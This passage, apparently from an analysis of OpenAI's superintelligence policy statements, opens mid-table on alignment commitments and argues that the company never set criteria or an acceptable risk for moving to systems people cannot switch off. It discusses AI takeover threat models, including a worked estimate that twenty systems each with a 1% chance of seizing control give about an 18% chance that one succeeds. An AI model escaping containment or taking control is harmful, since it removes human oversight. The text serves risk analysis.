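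| Superintelligence should exceed people only within agreed limits | A first limit, an inspector and a penalty |
| Each generation of AI should help align the next | A decision about what to do if the help comes too late |

OpenAI has made real progress on some related problems. In November 2025 it wrote only about *deploying* superintelligence, although a dangerous system could do harm while still in training, as the attack on Hugging Face showed the next summer. The November 2026 rules also cover research. But they are designed for models that people can still contain, so they don't address Yudkowsky's argument about a model that people can't.

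In the eight statements of 2023 to 2025, OpenAI did not explain what would justify moving from systems that people can switch off to the first system they might not be able to switch off. It described the earlier systems as practice and said superintelligence needs special treatment, but it never said what results from the practice would be good enough.

OpenAI also never said how large a chance of losing control it would accept. Any figure would be controversial, and nobody can yet calculate the chance with much confidence. But a decision to go ahead implies that the risk is low enough, even without a stated figure. The total risk also depends on other developers' decisions. If five developers each built four systems able to take control, and each system had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.
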